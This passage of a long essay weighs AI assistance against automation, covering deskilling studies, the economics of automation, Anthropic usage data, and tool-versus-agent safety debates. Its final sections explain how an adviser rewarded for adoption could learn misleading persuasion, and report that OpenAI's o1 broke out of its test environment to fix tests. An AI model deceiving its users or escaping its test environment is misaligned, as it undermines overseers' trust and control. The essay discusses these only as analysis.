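The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than people without AI. Asking the right questions may avoid the whole loss, but the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the difference could also arise because curious or able people both ask more questions and learn more. Only two people used the method in the last row, which is far too few to recommend it.

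Both trials tested people soon after they had practised something new, so neither shows that AI erodes skills people already have. Shen and Tamkin also told their participants to work as fast as they could, which discourages people from stopping to understand. But such pressure is common at work, so the result may still apply to an office with daily targets.

AI may also affect how long people are willing to struggle. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI and then continued without it. They solved fewer and skipped more of the later problems than people who had never had the AI. Part of this difference may be spurious. The researchers excluded participants who couldn't do basic fractions, but someone in the AI group could pass that check by copying the AI's answers.

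### Doctors who go back to working unaided

Evidence on established skill comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021, looking only at examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after.

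*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the findings on 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. Allowing for the margin of error, this six-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change.

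Doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so something else that changed that winter may explain the fall in the detection rate. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which could strongly affect what they found. The patients also differed between the two periods, but the proportion of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent, which makes the fall harder to explain because men were more likely to have adenomas.

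If the fall is real, it also affects how to interpret other trials of these systems. A review of 44 randomised trials found detection rates of 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of such a gap could arise because doctors who had grown used to the AI did worse without it. That would be a real hospital example of the caseworker's growing gain from assistance. Zhou thinks the idea is hard to support without checking which doctors in each trial had used AI before.

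A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

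| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI, but it is unclear whether they retained any of that skill afterwards. Their later rate was 36.3 per cent, but the apparent improvement disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, because those who had found the most growths from the start did a larger share of the later examinations. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. The experienced doctors' results are more precise, but their margin of error still allows a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be slightly smaller than the fall in Poland.

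The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. Experienced doctors in Norway had also gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they had never relied on it. The Polish study is closer to the situation of a hospital whose AI system fails for an afternoon, while a hospital that cancels its contract would eventually be in a situation more like the Norwegian study.

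### Longer records

Several studies from 2026 cover weeks, months or years. In a four-week study, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Rani and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions more accurately with an AI but became no better at answering before they consulted it. Their accuracy on new questions just after using it fell from week to week. Boredom may have contributed to this decline, and the study had no group without AI to rule that out.

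A three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues compared patent lawyers who used AI with lawyers who never had it. Yao reports that the lawyers with AI wrote better drafts, but in a later task without it, only the senior ones outperformed the comparison group. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor. Autor and colleagues think that some had learned faster with AI while others had relied on it instead of learning, so the average may hide large effects on individuals.

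Yao's own study covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for the traces it would probably leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice showed more of these traces improved more slowly in the site's contests. A typical difference in practice style was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6 per cent of the average gain. The pattern did not hold among people who had qualified for elite, supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants who reached the main university contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards the style that suggested AI use tended to score higher, though that result could be due to chance.

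Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI let through people who had used AI to practise more and stopped those who had used it to avoid practising. But talented people may differ from others in many ways, and a programmer who thinks carefully before submitting would leave some of the same traces as one who uses an AI assistant. Still, the association is small, which is evidence against any claim that AI has ruined this generation of programmers.

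Some workers appear to keep part of what they gain from AI when they work without it. In a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), staff who had worked with an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, some of whom said they had learned new skills with AI. The survey is weaker evidence because people can misjudge how AI affects them. Programmers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

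Nobody yet knows whether working with AI is building or eroding skill across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that AI companies' records show people using the skills they have but not whether they are learning new ones, and that the experiments that measure learning are small.

### Learning from stronger players

Go and chess offer more encouraging evidence, because professionals train with programs that beat them and then compete without help. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning. Players' moves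 improved markedly after such programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were better than earlier new moves.

Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, so professionals might have done little more than memorise the programs' openings. The measure also rewards players for choosing moves that the program rates highly. But these programs beat every human player, so their ratings are a good guide to winning, and the players had to remember and use what they had learned without a computer beside them.

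Schut and colleagues (2025) tested teaching more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, had learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal activity for ideas that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples. They gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas. The grandmasters first chose their own moves, then studied AlphaZero's, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than they had at first. With only four players, chance or practice may account for some of this improvement, but the result suggests a machine can teach the best people in a field something they didn't know.

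Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), cited by Yao, found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 people. Those who practised mathematics with solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who had no help.

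### Who does the thinking?

A Go player chooses a move, loses to the program and looks for the mistake, whereas a pupil with GPT Base could get an answer before trying the problem. This contrast suggests that people learn when they make an attempt, find out whether it was right and work out why. But the expert players and the Turkish pupils also differ in knowledge and motivation, so comparing them can't establish that the method of practice is the cause.

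Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people to make decisions about nutrition with different kinds of help from an AI. People who received a recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people without AI, while those who received only the explanation did learn. Because both groups received explanations, the difference seems to come from whether people had to reach the decision themselves.

Learners may not always need to attempt a problem before seeing the AI's answer. The ChatGPT experiment used worked solutions, and two of Shen and Tamkin's programmers did very well after having the AI write their code, because they then questioned the AI until they understood. But novices may find this harder than experts do. A grandmaster can connect a strange move with thousands of games, while a trainee caseworker may not know what is strange about a finished decision. That would fit the results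 for senior and junior patent lawyers.

Feedback affects whether people gain or lose skill, as well as how well they work with AI. Go players lose games when they misjudge a position, and they know that tournaments will test them without a computer. Caseworkers don't learn of their mistakes or face such tests unless their office arranges it. The office could have trainees decide one appeal in five before opening the AI aid, show them where they differed from it and from the tribunal, and test them without it twice a year. Trainees would close fewer appeals, and people tend to dislike having to answer before they see the AI's advice.

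Sometimes learners have no say in whether technology takes away their chance to practice. Yao cites Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which the expert at the controls no longer needed trainees' help. The usual way of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees had to devise their own. An office that gives routine appeals to an agent might also deprive its trainees of practice, even if they would have used an aid carefully.

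### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers doubt that performance without tools is the right thing to measure. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should still count when part of it happens outside. On this view, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga without part of her brain.

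Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but they did not say the same of every useful object. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains without checking. They also suggested that he must have accepted the information earlier and written it down for that reason.

Clark applied the argument to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always thought with the help of things outside their heads, and have worried about it at least since Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will weaken memory. Clark cites the Go players as evidence that AI can widen human thinking. But he wants people to learn when to rely on such tools and when to question them, a habit he calls "extended cognitive hygiene".

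*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) cites evidence of the losses that Clark considers normal. This research links heavy use of satellite navigation with weaker spatial memory, and internet access with an inflated sense of how much one knows. Weaker spatial memory may be a fair exchange for someone who always has a phone. Overestimating one's knowledge is more worrying, because people who do so will also misjudge when they need to check.

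A language model is less reliable than Otto's notebook, which contains only what he wrote in it. The model can give a caseworker a nonexistent regulation in the same confident style as a real one. The notebook counts as part of Otto's mind partly because he trusts it automatically, but trusting a language model that way is dangerous. Clark's remedy is for people to become better judges of the tool. That takes knowledge of the subject, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz results suggest that people who rely on an AI while learning may not gain that knowledge.

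Tools can also disappear. If Clark and Chalmers are right, taking away a tool that someone thinks with resembles an injury, which makes dependence more serious. Otto relies on his notebook because he can't regain his memory, whereas a trainee caseworker who relies on AI could have learned the regulations. It makes sense to judge Otto by what he can do with the notebook, but judging the trainee by what she can do with AI would miss a skill she never had the chance to form.

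Otto also owns his notebook, whereas the company that runs a language model can raise its price, withdraw it, or change its answers overnight, which a user may not notice. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept that AI is becoming part of how people think, and conclude that safety depends on how the person and the AI regulate each other as well as on constraining the AI from outside. They point out that earlier tools mostly stored information or carried out procedures, whereas generative AI also weighs evidence and recommends what to do. Someone who habitually accepts its conclusions hands over the authority to decide what is true, and that authority becomes concentrated if millions of people consult the same system.

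They blame "unstructured delegation", in which the AI takes over judgement without anyone deciding what people should still do, and don't object to losing a skill as such. They would require AI systems to justify their answers, show uncertainty and draw on varied sources. Their position paper reports no experiment, and the first two requirements resemble the explanations and confidence scores that have often failed to improve people's decisions. None of the three would stop a supplier from changing the system. To guard against that, the caseworker would need a version that stays the same until she or her office agrees to replace it, and she would need to keep enough skill to notice if the new one is worse.

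## Why do companies and researchers favour automation, and what could change that?

Employers may favour automation even where assistance would do more good overall, because they can lose some of the benefit of training people. For example, a benefits office that makes its trainees decide some appeals without AI closes fewer appeals this year but has better caseworkers later. If those caseworkers then take jobs with an insurer, the insurer gets part of the value of their training. If the office buys an AI agent instead, it keeps whatever it saves in wages.

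Economists would call that a market failure, meaning that people who respond sensibly to their own incentives end up with a worse result than they could have had. But a company may also automate because the machine does the job better or more cheaply, which is not a market failure.

### Skills that leave with the worker

Suppose the insurer can spend $15,000 teaching a claims clerk to handle difficult cases with an AI aid. She then produces $10,000 more a year and stays for three years, so the training creates $30,000 of value. But other insurers also want her new skill, and her employer has to pay her $6,000 more a year to keep her. The employer gains only $4,000 a year, or $12,000 in total, which is $3,000 less than the training cost, so it has no reason to offer the training.

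The economist Gary Becker gave the classic reply in *Human Capital* (1964). If the clerk gets most of the gain, she has a reason to pay for the training, for example by accepting lower wages while she learns. She gains $18,000 over the three years, so if she paid $5,000 of the cost, both she and the insurer would gain. The market fails only if something prevents this bargain. She may have no savings, or no way to judge whether the training is good. In a 1997 paper, Daron Acemoglu identified another obstacle. Later employers who can pay her less than her skill is worth to them also gain from the training, without contributing to its cost.

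This reasoning applies to any transferable skill. Whether it explains much about which AI tools companies buy is still a guess.

### Replacing well-paid workers

In their paper on pro-worker AI, Acemoglu and colleagues focus instead on bargaining power. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because a very profitable product depends on what they know. Economists call the excess a rent. Managers can turn it into profit by making the workers easier to replace, and they may use a machine to do this even if it wastes resources.

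Suppose a team earns 60 for producing goods worth 100. Elsewhere, it could earn 40 for producing goods worth 40. The table compares keeping the team with buying one of two machines that make the same goods.

| | Keep the team | Machine costing 50 | Machine costing 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners receive | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| Workers receive | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 105 |

The owners gain from either machine, and the workers lose 20 either way. Only the more expensive machine is a market failure, because it leaves the two groups with less in total. The cheaper machine increases their total, and the objection to it is about fairness.

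Acemoglu and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that companies do aim automation at tasks with high rents, and that this reduces workers' earnings. They add that managers in conflict with a union may automate to depend less on its members. Of the mechanisms they describe, this one is the most plausible example of a failure, although the evidence comes from decades of automation before language models.

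### Taxing a clerk and taxing software

A government that taxes wages more heavily than machines gives companies a further reason to automate. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated effective tax rates, which account for deductions. The rate on American labour was 25.5 to 33.5 per cent. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s, and to 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. About half the decline came from rules that let companies deduct more of the cost of equipment early.

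The insurer might, for example, be able to give the same work to a clerk or to software. The clerk wants $35,000 a year after tax, so at a tax rate of 30 per cent she costs the insurer $50,000. The software costs $44,000 a year in upkeep and replacement, and its investors want a return of $4,750 after tax. Only the return is taxed, at 5 per cent, so the insurer has to pay investors $5,000, which brings the total for the software to $49,000. The insurer saves $1,000 a year by automating, though without taxes the clerk would have been $13,750 cheaper.

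| | Clerk | Software |
|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $35,000 | $48,750 |
| Labour taxed at 30 per cent, software at 5 per cent | $50,000 | $49,000 |
| Labour taxed at 18.22 per cent, software at 26.65 per cent | $42,800 | $50,500 |

The last row uses the rates that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo consider best. Most of the change comes from the lower tax on the clerk. Raising the tax on software alone would make her cheaper by only about $500, because most of the software's cost is not taxable.

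They calculate that moving the country from its 2010s tax system to these rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4.02 per cent. The gain in welfare would be much smaller, worth about 0.38 per cent of consumption. In their model, the tax code causes the excessive automation, because companies choose the right amount once the tax rates are right.

The result depends on how investors and workers respond to tax. BloombergQuint explains that capital is usually taxed lightly on the argument that investors cut back much more than workers do when taxed. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo reply that the two responses are about equally strong. ITIF (2020), a Washington technology policy think tank, rejected their comparison of tax rates and argued that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth.

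Some evidence cited in the tax study fits poorly with its conclusion. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared American counties that benefited more and less from early tax deductions for equipment. Investment rose by 3.3 per cent more and employment by 2 per cent more in the counties that benefited more, with no change in wages. Cheaper equipment seems to have brought jobs to those counties, though some may have come at the expense of others.

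The estimates also predate the AI boom and a 2025 law that made the immediate deduction for equipment permanent. A company that rents a language model by the month still faces the heavier tax on employing clerks, but it buys no equipment to run the model, so it benefits from the light tax on equipment only if the supplier passes the saving on.

### Momentum and prestige

The leading AI companies have built their products, skills and sales teams around automation, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect them to continue. Start-ups follow because they hope to sell to these companies or be bought by them. Automation software is also ready to sell, while a tool that opens up a new kind of work may take years to develop.

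If customers would pay for better aids, though, a company should eventually profit from supplying them, and Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the market may correct itself. The argument that the market favours automation too much is strongest where a few companies can keep newcomers out, and weak where customers have compared the two kinds of product and prefer automation.

They also blame an "ideological vision" in which machines that surpass people at everything are the field's highest goal. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu said that government alone could not change the direction of AI, and that industry researchers would need different priorities. But a belief in general AI can also be a business forecast. A company that expects AI to do everything within five years would be foolish to spend those years on a tool for mechanics. Acemoglu and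 colleagues doubt that such AI is close. If they are right, the company has made a mistake, which isn't the same as a market failure. The mistake becomes society's problem if many companies make it and workers bear part of the loss.

Researchers gain prestige when their systems do well on tests. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, researchers conventionally count a problem as solved when an AI working alone beats people, and few tests reward an AI for teaching its user anything. A laboratory that paid for a good test of people and AI working together would help its competitors as much as itself, so each laboratory has a reason to wait for another to do it. Economists call this a market failure, and it also leads companies to spend too little on basic research. It is not known how much investment would shift if tests were better.

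### What companies say they gain

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American businesses that use Claude. The results only partly support the idea that employers want lower wage bills. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, interviewees described most of their gains as more output, not lower costs. The most valuable uses usually required businesses to change people's roles.

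Yet two thirds of those businesses also hired fewer people than they would have without AI, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian account of the interviews. Only two abolished a job and dismissed the person who held it. Nine used fewer contractors, often abroad, whose tasks were already described precisely enough to hand to someone else. (TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* gives a much lower figure for reduced hiring, 11 per cent of organisations.) All 58 were paying customers who had kept using Claude, so the interviews leave out businesses that gave up on it.

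Automation also ran into reluctance from experts, an obstacle that the economic models leave out. A company often needs its experts' help to automate their work, and they have little reason to give it. One interviewee compared helping to digging one's own grave. Another company tried to double its expert reviewers' output with automated approvals, and its managers considered handing out gift cards when the reviewers resisted. Elsewhere, workers kept quiet about the time they saved, and one manager complained that they spent ten free hours a week walking their dogs.

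### Counting conversations with Claude

Each edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, the source of the usage data in the payroll study, sorts conversations into five types, two automating and three augmenting. A conversation counts as automating if the user hands over a task with little discussion ("translate this document") or only asks for adjustments to the result. It counts as augmenting if the user works through a task with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check the user's own work.

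Anthropic (2026) gives these shares for its chat service in the January edition:

| Date of conversations | Augmenting | Automating |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

Kulveit and colleagues cite the rise in the augmenting share from 47 to 52 per cent, which only partly reversed an earlier fall. According to PPC Land, the share had reached 53 per cent by February 2026, still below its starting level.

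Businesses can also use Claude outside the chat service, by connecting it directly to their own software. Anthropic classified 77 per cent of that use as automating in its September 2025 edition, and found in its March 2026 edition that programming work was moving from chat to this direct connection. When automated work leaves the chat service, the remaining conversations can look more collaborative even if nobody has changed how they work.

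Anthropic's June 2026 edition acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. When people used chat or Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks, to write a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 rounds of discussion. With Claude Code, a programming agent, the median session that produced a blog post had one human instruction.

The categories fit the two programmes badly. If a caseworker decides an appeal and asks Claude to draft the letter and then make it friendlier, the index counts this as automating, although she made the decision. It counts as augmenting when a manager spends an hour with Claude working out how to run the office without caseworkers. The index also gives a two-minute question the same weight as a long project. In February 2026, 42 per cent of chat conversations were personal. The index is useful for spotting changes in how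 people talk to Claude, but it can't show whether AI makes their work more valuable.

People's own descriptions also differ from the index. HackerNoon's *Anthropic Asked 1,250 People How They Really Use AI* reports that 65 per cent of the professionals Anthropic interviewed called their use augmenting, compared with 47 per cent in the index. Some may have edited Claude's work after the conversation ended, and others may like to think of themselves as in charge.

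### How much research Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different measure of its own research and development. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Claude led less than 1 per cent of this work in February and 26 per cent in August. Claude "leads" a task when it carries it out from beginning to end under human supervision. Claude either led or collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, so collaboration accounted for at least 64 per cent.

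Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which could be too strict or too lenient about what counts as leading, and outsiders can't check them without seeing the work. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, with early access to its own models and staff who build AI. Even so, the speed of the change is a reason not to take the steady chat figures as a sign that people and AI have settled into partnership. Both measures can be right, because one covers customers' conversations and the other covers tasks inside a single company.

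*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the AI agents staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and many were building tools to monitor agents instead. Junior technical posts also made up a smaller share of the company's hiring.

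### The UTOPIA project

In most workplaces, managers choose the technology, and the people who use it are told later. In the 1970s, when computers began to threaten skilled work, trade unions and researchers in Scandinavia ran projects that gave workers a say. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to these projects. In participatory design, the people a system will affect help decide what it does. Workers teach designers how the work is done and learn from them what the technology could do.

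The best-known case is UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to 1985. Newspapers were replacing the typographers who laid out pages by hand, and the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union could either accept the systems on sale, which would deskill its members, or resist them. The union therefore joined Swedish and Danish researchers to design a system that would use typographers' skills.

The researchers began with written descriptions of possible systems, which meant little to the typographers. They then built a mock workstation out of cardboard and plywood, with a slide projector in place of a screen, and the typographers could easily judge whether they could do their work on it. The typographers acted out making up a page and said what they needed at each step. For example, a screen of that period couldn't show a whole page legibly, so the typographers had to work out how to move between the page and its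 details.

A supplier used UTOPIA's ideas in a system tried out at the Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet, but the system was not a commercial success. Within a few years, desktop publishing let journalists and designers lay out pages themselves, and most of the typographers' trade disappeared. UTOPIA is good evidence that workers can help design complicated technology, but it gives little reason to think that a well-designed tool can save a trade when a cheaper tool makes that trade unnecessary.

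Training a leading AI model can cost more than a billion dollars, and Elmqvist and colleagues concede that no community can realistically take part at that scale. They concentrate on systems that organisations build on top of such models, where caseworkers could still decide which records the system shows and when it must wait for their input. They also cite Delgado and colleagues, who found that most participation in AI projects comes after developers have made the main decisions. There are exceptions, such as the translation systems for more than 30 African languages that contributors without formal training helped to build.

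### What workers would choose

Shao, Zope and colleagues asked American workers how much of their work people should still do. In 47 of the 104 occupations surveyed, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. The researchers also matched the products of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in the survey. About 41 per cent of the matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate. This suggests that investors aren't following workers' preferences closely, though the share is no worse than chance, because workers favoured automating fewer than half of the tasks.

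Anthropic found a similar mixture when it asked Claude users in 2026 what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work with AI, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts. The respondents were frequent users, about 30 per cent were in computing and only 12 per cent were women, so they don't represent workers in general.

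Workers' preferences alone can't settle the matter. A caseworker may want to keep a task that a claimant wants done faster, and an experienced worker may oppose a tool that helps newcomers.

### Changing the incentives

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine kinds of policy but admit that it is hard to target work that complements people "in the abstract". Officials would have to classify a tool before people use it, which is the problem Gans raised. This objection weakens the case for some policies more than others.

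**Tax reform.** Taxing labour and machinery more equally would remove a reason to automate without requiring officials to classify any tool. Brookings, which published the tax study, describes smaller early deductions for equipment as one way to do this. In the insurer's case, cutting the tax on wages would have a larger effect, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also consider a special tax on automation. They estimate that a tax of 10.15 per cent, with other taxes unchanged, would raise employment by 1.14 per cent. Companies would automate a task only if the machine cut its cost by more than 10.15 per cent, so the insurer's software, which saves 2 per cent, would no longer be worth buying. The objection is very strong here, because tax inspectors would have to decide which software replaces a person. The Tax Foundation, another American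 think tank, also complains that the researchers ignore what displaced workers go on to do. A cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine may do something more useful elsewhere in the shop.

**Public purchasing.** Governments can create demand for aids by buying them. Public insurance programmes paid for 43 per cent of America's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, and 92 per cent of spending on schools is public. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, for example, that Medicare and Medicaid could pay for more care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools.

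Purchasing power can spread technology, but it does not ensure that the technology helps the people using it. After a 2009 law offered American hospitals money for adopting electronic records, the share that had them rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than a decade. But a 2016 study by Christine Sinsky and colleagues found that American doctors spent almost two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients.

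Buyers could avoid some of the guesswork by paying for results. A school system could try several aids with randomly chosen teachers and buy the one that most improved teaching without weakening teachers' ability to work unaided. It would then be measuring the aids' effects instead of predicting them, but trials take time, and a supplier can change its model after winning the contract. Trials also can't show whether schools will later hire fewer teachers.

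**Worker voice.** Unions, works councils or worker directors could negotiate over how an employer uses AI. People who do a job often know which tasks they could safely give up, so officials wouldn't need to work that out. In 2023 Hollywood writers won a contract that lets them use AI if the studio agrees but bars studios from requiring it. The contract protects each writer's choice about using AI, but a studio can still order fewer scripts.

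Worker directors don't seem to deter investment, despite a common worry that workers with more power will block it. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) studied a 1994 German reform that ended a rule giving workers a third of the board seats in newly founded stock corporations. Companies still under the old rule invested more than those without it, and paid similar wages. The effect of worker directors on the choice between aids and agents hasn't been tested. Worker representation also tends to protect people who already have jobs, and young applicants and claimants usually have no seat.

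**Ownership of expertise.** Companies increasingly train AI on records of how their best employees work, and Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give those employees some control over the result. If employers had to pay for this knowledge, automation would save them less money, and experts who shared in the proceeds might be more willing to help build the system.

Setting a price for workers' records is difficult. Suppose the records of 1,000 caseworkers train an agent that saves $10 million a year, and the law gives them a tenth of the saving. Each would receive $1,000 a year, which would replace little of the income of someone who loses a $50,000 job. If each caseworker had to bargain alone, the price might be close to zero, because the agent would work almost as well without any one person's records.

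Such a law wouldn't require officials to sort good tools from bad ones, but it would raise the cost of both. The call-centre assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied had learned from the conversations of the best staff. A rule that made those conversations expensive would have discouraged building that assistant as well as a machine to replace the staff.

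## Is augmenting people safer than building autonomous agents?

Safety could justify limits on autonomous agents even if nobody lost a job to them. People might lose control of an agent, use it to do harm, or gradually lose their influence over a society that agents run. With augmentation, the machine affects the world only through a person. That helps most against loss of control and least against misuse, since the person may be the one who means harm.

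### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute expected someone to build a superhuman machine that pursued a goal, and it wanted to work out which goals would be safe. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's ablest people had checked the machine's design. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

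He preferred tools to agents. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Tools and agents both first work out which action would do best on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool explains it to the user. If programmers can separate working out the best action from carrying it out, they can leave out the instruction to act.

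The drafting aid in the benefits office may misjudge an appeal as badly as the agent would, but it can't send the refusal or stop the rent money. The caseworker can catch the mistake, and she can close the program if it behaves strangely. The agent may repeat its mistake in hundreds of cases before anyone checks on it.

Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user, because it isn't trying to achieve anything. That depends on how developers train it. Suppose a manager asks an AI how to clear the backlog of appeals. Plan A would clear 100 a week, but an honest description has only an even chance of persuading her. Plan B would clear 80, and she is 90 per cent likely to adopt it because it sounds easier. If developers reward the AI for the number of appeals the office goes on to clear, plan B earns more on average:

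Plan A: 0.5 × 100 = 50

Plan B: 0.9 × 80 = 72

An AI trained this way learns to recommend what people will accept, and it could score even higher by describing a plan misleadingly. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer then at Oxford, suggests having the AI predict what would happen if the manager adopted each plan. Plan A then comes first, and the AI gains nothing by persuading her. He warns that competition might still favour systems that tell customers what they like to hear.

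A tool's honest advice may also lead its user to stop using it as a tool. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes good use of every resource, and the AI is one of its user's most powerful resources. The manager may learn that the fastest way to clear the backlog is to let the AI decide the appeals.

### Why agents might win

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools. Customers would rather have a car that drives itself than directions to follow. People also slow machines down. For example, if a trader's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed of trading.

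Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size. Similarly, an AI that picks its own data and experiments can learn more from less data. Gwern also gives a short proof that, with enough training, an agent should do at least as well as a tool, and better wherever acting helps, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

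The proof is about performance and doesn't show whether the agent would be as safe. Many of the choices Gwern lists, such as which part of a picture to examine closely, take place inside the computer. A system can make those choices and still leave decisions about the outside world to a person. So the argument from intelligence counts much less against a capable aid than against a very passive tool. The argument from speed is harder to answer.

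Gwern's best point is that Google Maps itself redirects traffic, because millions of drivers follow its directions. If it sends each driver down the route that looks fastest for them, it can jam a side street and slow everyone down. When enough people follow a tool's advice without thinking, the effect is much the same as if the tool had acted directly.

It may also be hard to train a very capable system that stays passive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that models tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. But o1 was able to run commands during that test, and a model that can only write text would have had to ask someone to run them.

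### Bounded services

Drexler doubted that customers needed a general-purpose agent. They want specific tasks done, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or designing a spacecraft, and separate AI services could do each of these. Developers could test every component, have independent systems criticise one another's plans, and keep the software that develops new services separate from the services themselves. Some services would be agents with limited tasks. Drexler thought the danger came from open-ended goals, which an agent doesn't need in order to act.

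By that standard, the benefits office's agent might be quite safe if it has a fixed budget and no purpose beyond deciding appeals, but it would still replace the caseworker. People can therefore adopt Drexler's proposal to avoid dangerous agents without choosing augmentation.

His forecast has held up less well than his engineering advice. He argued that general agents would offer "no compelling value", but companies now sell agents built on general models that can do many kinds of work. He conceded that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, that several services together might behave like an agent nobody designed, and that someone would probably build general agents unless others prevented it.

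### Scientist AI

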